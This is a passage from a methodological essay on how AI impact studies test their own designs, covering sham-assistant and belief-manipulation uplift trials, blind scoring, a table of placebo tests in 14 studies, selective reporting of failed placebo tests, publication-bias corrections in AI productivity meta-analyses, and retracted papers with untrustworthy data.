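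The sham group should have access to the same web pages as the control group, because otherwise the search function could itself be useful. A bigger problem is that people in the sham group may quickly notice that their assistant is no good, and then their expectations no longer match those of the AI group. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference would also require about 2,400 people per group, far more than most uplift trials have.

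Another option is to give everyone the same model but tell half of them that it is the newest available and the other half that it is out of date. Any difference in performance must come from what people believe about the model. This design doesn't need a convincing fake, but it measures only the effect of high expectations compared with low ones. Both designs involve deceiving participants, who would need an explanation afterwards.

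The programmers' expectations probably do not explain the slowdown METR found. They expected AI to help, so if that belief had made them work harder with it, AI should have looked better. But the belief may also have led them to use AI when it didn't help. Some said the trial had made them overuse AI, which would exaggerate the slowdown compared with normal work.

In the biology trial, control participants became more convinced over time that language models would have helped them, while participants who had the models became less convinced. That belief could have discouraged the control group, but the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that it did.

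Whether a trial should remove the effect of participants' expectations depends on its purpose. An employer who plans to tell staff they are getting AI wants to measure the total effect, expectations included. A company testing whether its model can provide dangerous information wants to measure what the model's answers contribute. But if AI makes someone feel capable enough to attempt something dangerous, that extra confidence is part of the risk.

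### Blind scoring and reporting standards

The biology trial shows that scorers can be blind even when participants are not. Participants submitted their work under code numbers, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The organisers lowered the threshold for success in one task after the trial had ended but before learning who was in which group, so they could not have known which group the change would help.

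METR could also compare the quality of the code. Some programmers in the second trial said the quality of their work differed when they used AI, so comparing only time is incomplete. Independent reviewers could grade the finished code without being told whether the programmer had used AI. AI-written code may be recognisable, so the reviewers should also guess which tasks involved AI, and the blinding worked if their guesses are no better than chance.

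Existing reporting standards only partly cover these checks. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain that CONSORT-AI, a checklist for medical trials, includes the AI's version as an item to report but is based on the assumption that the AI stays the same. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, does not cover randomised trials with people. Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines, which address model updates and the control group's use of AI.

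They also propose four levels of transparency. At the first, researchers state which open-science practices they followed; at the second, they share their materials; at the third, an independent party verifies them; and at the fourth, other researchers repeat the work. Hong and colleagues' published plan and code meet much of the second level. A system card is hard to assess even at the first level if it does not make clear how long participants had for a task.

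Kelly and colleagues set the threshold for statistical significance at p = 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, when a causal claim is new. The slowdown in METR's first trial would not meet this threshold, because its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, so it would need confirmation from another trial. METR's second trial could not provide that because the tools had changed and too many programmers no longer wanted to work without them.

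## How often AI impact studies report these tests, and what a reported pass is worth

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI impact studies run falsification tests. Reviews sort the studies in other ways. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) groups them by research design and by how complex the work was. *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work, workers, and the labor market* (Chanoi, 2026) introduces a database that readers can filter by analytical framework and other characteristics. *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing* (TechEquity, 2026) examines the data and methods of 28 widely cited studies of job losses.

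The closest thing to a count of study quality is a meta-analysis of 23 programming studies, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which rated each study's risk of bias on standard forms. Productivity studies with a lower risk found an average gain of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for those with a higher risk. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but it is large enough to be a concern. These ratings don't show how many studies ran falsification tests, since they record a rater's judgment of how a study was likely to go wrong, while a falsification test involves checking the study's own data for the error.

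A proper count would start from a random sample of AI impact studies, whether or not they mention a placebo test. About 100 studies would be enough to estimate the share that run one, with a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points.

### Checks in 14 studies

Until someone does that, a small, unrepresentative tally can at least show what these tests look like. The table below covers 14 studies from 2025 and 2026 whose main results do not rely on random assignment. Ten are cases from earlier sections, and the other four are papers that describe such tests. Because many of the 14 were included for their tests, the table makes the tests look more common than they are.

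The four recent papers cover very different subjects:

- *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) compares wages in neighbourhoods with high and low exposure to AI.
- *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studies financial analysts' reports after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform.
- *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studies bans on AI-generated content on the Stack Exchange websites.
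- *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares the number of posts in different Reddit communities before and after the launch.

| Study | Comparison | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Support agents with and without an assistant | Earlier trends | Flat |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | Earlier trends | Not parallel |
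| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedish workers in more and less exposed jobs | Earlier trends | Not parallel at any age |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users | Earlier trends | Users' pay already rising slightly faster |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | American firms that adopted AI and other firms | Earlier trends | Parallel |
| *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* | Neighbourhoods with more and less exposure | Earlier trends | Passed in the main design, failed in a second |
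| *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* | Communities with and without a ban | Earlier trends and a placebo test | Main findings described as robust |
| *Generative AI for Analysts* | Reports that cite FactSet and other reports | Placebo treatment: rival data companies | No significant effect |
| *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* | Publishers that blocked AI crawlers and others | Placebo population | No significant effect, but noisy |
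| Kusumegi and colleagues | Researchers' output before and after ChatGPT | Placebo date | Roughly zero |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Programmers before and after model releases | Month without a release | Apparent effect, so the main test uses another comparison |
| *Faster Completion, Less Learning* | Maths problems that AI solves well and badly | Four placebo dates | Slight drift, opposite to the main result |
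| *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* | Reddit communities and controls | 66 placebo dates | Drift in three of four measures |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopies before and after AI | No test of earlier trends or a false date | |

In seven of the 13 studies with a check, at least one result showed a difference where there should have been none. Some of these differences were small, and some affected only an analysis that the researchers did not rely on. Reporting them is to the researchers' credit. The Beijing paper, for example, gives p-values of 0.916 for the earlier trends in its main design and 0.004 in its second, and warns readers to treat the second estimate with caution. (A high p-value can also come from a weak test.)

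The Reddit study has the most thorough check of the 14. Its researchers compared two six-month periods, matched by season, at every possible date before ChatGPT's release. One measure fell at all 66 dates, by 18% on average, so a study using it would have found a decline even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers' preferred measure showed an average change of almost exactly zero, but it ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise depending on the date, so a test at a single placebo date could have given a reassuring result or an alarming one.

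Neighbouring dates share ten of their twelve months of data, so the 66 dates do not amount to 66 separate tests. The researchers also chose their measure because it passed. That is a sensible way to choose, but the same dates can no longer independently check the choice.

The analysts study relies on a weaker argument. If reports had improved because all data companies were upgrading their products, reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ should have improved too. The estimates for those reports were not significant, and the paper presents this as confirmation that FactSet's AI platform caused the improvement. As with the invented AI tool in the flu section, the estimates for FactSet reports and for the other reports need to be compared directly.

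### What a test could have missed

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, interpret their result by comparing it with an estimate for an earlier period. In one version of their analysis, American employment grew about 2.7% less between 2022 and 2025 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The same analysis for 2016 to 2019 gave 1.6% less, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot separate the later pattern from the earlier one, although many papers would report the earlier result as a pass. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

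Meng and Chen focus on studies that found no clear effect of AI on jobs. They compare the results with an extreme case in which all the time that workers say AI saves them turns into lost employment. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI, so in the extreme case an occupation that did 10% of its work with AI would lose roughly 3.6% of its jobs. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one well-known comparison, its confidence interval included losses of up to 3.9%, and the interval for a second comparison included losses of up to 4.5%, so neither could rule out even the extreme case.

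This calculation assumes that the time people spend using AI is proportional to their occupation's exposure score, which nobody has shown. Meng and Chen also acknowledge making several choices after seeing the results. But the calculation explains how "no clear effect" and "large effect" can both fit the same data while AI accounts for only about 4% to 6% of working hours.

Their companion study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies placebo dates to the dispute about young workers. As Meng and Chen summarise it, similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, and generative AI did not cause them. Those earlier declines are better evidence for the hiring-slump explanation than the slump of early 2020, when exposed workers did relatively well. But they do not show that the current decline has the same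 cause, since there was no official recession in 2022 or 2023.

### Counts from other fields

Studies in other disciplines have mostly counted the papers that use falsification tests. Eggers and colleagues, for example, found that the use of placebo tests grew rapidly in political science, but this doesn't show what share of the articles that needed a placebo test had one. Some of the growth may also come from researchers starting to use the name for something they already did.

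*Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"*, by Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, lists 110 tests from four of the field's journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 64 changed the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population. The list leaves out most of the simplest tests, so the true share of tests that changed the outcome is probably higher.

A pass can mean very little, as one entry shows. Bayer and Urpelainen studied whether democracies are more likely to adopt feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable electricity. Their placebo outcomes were climate policies with less political appeal, but few countries adopted them, so the test had little power. In one version the placebo estimate was larger than the main effect, and Eggers and colleagues note that the test "passes" only because the placebo estimate's standard error is so large.

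*The State of Use and Utility of Negative Controls in Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (2024), a review of medicines research that Bots and colleagues cite, found that about 81% of its 184 studies used negative controls to detect bias and 9% to correct it. The review can't show how common negative controls are, because it included only studies that used them.

### Failed tests that disappear

If researchers reported every placebo test, some would fail by chance. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, used this fact to look for unreported failures. When the true placebo effect is zero, 5% of tests should be significant at the 5% level, half of them in the same direction as the study's main result. Failures in that direction undermine the main result because they suggest that the same bias produced both.

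Dreber and colleagues collected the placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 leading economics journals between 2009 and 2021. The median paper had eight. On average, only 1.29% of a paper's tests were significant in the same direction as its main result, about half the 2.5% expected by chance. The true shortfall is probably larger, because some designs must have been flawed, and flawed designs should fail these tests more often.

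A short calculation gives an idea of how many failures are missing. Let $f$ be the share of all tests that fail in the embarrassing direction and $r$ the chance that such a failure gets published, and suppose that all other results get published. The share of failures among published tests is then

$$\frac{f r}{f r + (1 - f)}$$

If every design was sound, $f$ is 2.5%, and a published share of 1.29% implies that $r$ is about 0.51, so roughly half of the failures are missing. If flawed designs raise $f$ to 10%, $r$ is 0.12, and nearly nine in ten are missing.

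Significant placebo results could also be rare because standard errors are too large, even if no one is hiding failures. In that case, failures in both directions should be equally rare. Dreber and colleagues found that 1.82% of tests were significant in the opposite direction, which is not significantly different from either 2.5% or 1.29%. When they left out five papers that were hard to classify, the two figures were almost the same, 1.14% and 1.23%. So the direction of the failures does not clearly point to concealment. But other research suggests that standard errors in this kind of work are more often too small, as in the shark-attack study, so selective reporting remains the more likely explanation.

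Between 98.9% and 100% of the economics papers also concluded that their placebo tests supported the design, depending on how one reads four ambiguous papers. The 14 AI studies report bad results more often, but the comparison is unfair. Many of them are working papers that no journal has yet selected, and some were included because a check went wrong. And most of their bad results concern earlier trends, which Dreber and colleagues think researchers should not call placebo tests, because there is often little reason to expect the trends to be exactly parallel.

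### How much a selected pass is worth

It matters who removes the failures. Suppose that researchers report every test they run, but journals reject papers with a failed one. A pass in a published paper is then still worth what the Bayesian formula in the flu section gives. A test with 80% power multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 4.75. Readers would get a false idea of how often designs fail, but not of the paper in front of them. (They would still face the problem Roth found, that estimates which pass by luck can be more biased.)

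The pass loses much of its value if the researcher tries several tests and reports only one that passed. A flawed design now has several chances. If $k$ is the number of independent tests, the reported pass multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1 - p_0^{\,k}}{1 - p_1^{\,k}}$$

where $p_0$ is the false-alarm rate and $p_1$ the power, as before. With $p_0$ at 5% and $p_1$ at 80%, choosing the best of three tests cuts the factor from 4.75 to 2.0, and choosing the best of five cuts it to 1.5. If the same researcher had instead reported all three tests and all three had passed, the odds would have risen by a factor of 107. A reader who sees one pass cannot tell how many tests lie behind it.

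Dreber and colleagues cannot say whether authors or journals are responsible for the missing failures. Tests that left the researcher little choice therefore deserve the most weight. For example, the sweep of every possible date on Reddit left little choice, at least over dates, so it deserves more weight than a test of a single placebo date with no stated reason.

### Registering the tests in advance

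Registering a placebo test before running it would deal with part of this problem, because readers could compare the plan with the paper. Dreber and colleagues suggest this and also Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers collect the data, so a failed test can't affect the decision.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers list every version of a robustness check they plan to run and report all the results. The same rule would suit placebo tests. The paper concerns experiments on AI systems, where researchers create their own data. Economists mostly analyse existing records, so they would find it hard to prove that they hadn't looked at the data before registering a plan. If the data are complicated, they may also need to see them before they can work out which placebo tests are possible.

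Studies of AI are well suited to preregistration because much of the relevant data does not exist yet. Lodefalk and colleagues had to use 2023 occupations for Swedish workers in 2024 and 2025. Researchers could register both the main analysis and the test for misclassified jobs before the next edition of the occupation register comes out. They could do the same for next year's payroll records, or for data from the months around a new model's release.

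A useful registered plan would name the control, explain why it should share the suspected bias, and give the equivalence range and the test's power. Registration does not fix a badly chosen control or increase the power of a test that has only 30%. It also leaves some room for discretion. Dreber and colleagues registered their own study and had a research assistant hold back the list of papers until they had done so, but they still had to judge which tests to count.

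### Publication bias in studies of AI productivity

Selective reporting can also affect the main estimates, but there the incentive is the opposite, since researchers and journals tend to prefer significant results. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, checked 45 studies of AI at work for selective reporting. Before any correction, their preferred average was a productivity gain of 16.7%.

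To test for publication bias, they examined whether less precise estimates were larger:

$$\text{estimate}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i + \text{error}_i$$

$SE_i$ is the standard error of estimate $i$. A small, noisy study needs a large estimate to reach significance, so if only significant results get published, $\beta_1$ will be positive. The constant $\beta_0$ is the expected estimate from a perfectly precise study. In Coupé and Wu's preferred version of the model, $\beta_1$ was clearly positive and $\beta_0$ was only 7.4%.

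They then followed a common rule of replacing the standard error with its square if the first correction still finds an effect. That brought the estimate back to 16.7%, and they concluded that publication bias is probably not a major factor. This seems too confident. The version that gives 7.4% fits the data much better than the one that gives 16.7% on the standard measure they used to choose between other models (−71 against 10, where lower is better). The rule has a theoretical justification, and measures of fit aren't always comparable between such models, but the data don't establish that the larger figure is right.

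However, noisy studies can find larger effects for a legitimate reason. Small studies often take place in laboratories, with short, well-defined tasks that may suit AI. Maier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies of programming, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Less precise studies had larger effects, but a method for estimating the number of missing studies gave zero. They think real differences between settings could explain the pattern. If so, 7.4% would be too harsh a correction for laboratory tasks, and 16.7% would be a poor guide to ordinary work.

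Tests for publication bias have given different results in research on AI and learning. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average effect to about a third. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching, found weak evidence against publication bias, but its estimate of the effect is imprecise, ranging from zero to 0.72 standard deviations.

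None of these corrections removes a bias that the studies share. *94 Studies Measured What AI Did to the Job Market*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, describes a review by Nassim Dehouche that found a median fall of 23% in advertisements for junior and mid-level software and content jobs between 2022 and 2024. The post argues that no plausible economic influence could fully explain a fall that large. But all the studies cover the same hiring slump. If the slump lowered every estimate by 15 percentage points, the median would also be 15 points too low, however many studies the review included. The timing evidence from Iscenko and Curto Millet and from Frank and colleagues, which Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also highlights, is more useful for checking for such a bias than another dozen estimates from the same years.

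### Data that nobody can trust

All these tests assume that the data are what the researchers say they are. In May 2025 a journal in the same group as *Nature* published a meta-analysis that recommended wider use of ChatGPT in education. The journal retracted it in April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", as GovTech reported. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* had already cast doubt on the conclusion by correcting for missing studies, but such a correction is not designed to find errors in the included ones.

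In a more serious case, a widely discussed 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that an AI tool greatly increased the discovery of new materials. The university disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

No falsification test protects against fabricated data, because the test uses the same data as the main estimate. Suppose someone invents records for 1,000 scientists. They give each scientist a constant level of output, add random noise, and raise output by 40% from the month the scientist supposedly got an AI tool. The earlier trends will be flat. False start dates before the supposed one will produce a significant result about 5% of the time, as they should. A placebo outcome will show no effect unless the inventor adds one. The invented study would pass more cleanly than most honest ones, because real workplaces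 have new managers, busy seasons and missing records.

Finding such a problem takes a different kind of check, in which someone outside the research team confirms that the company took part, traces a sample of the records to their source, or obtains the data independently. This is easier with official registers such as those in the Danish study, which other approved researchers can use, than with private records from a company the paper does not name.
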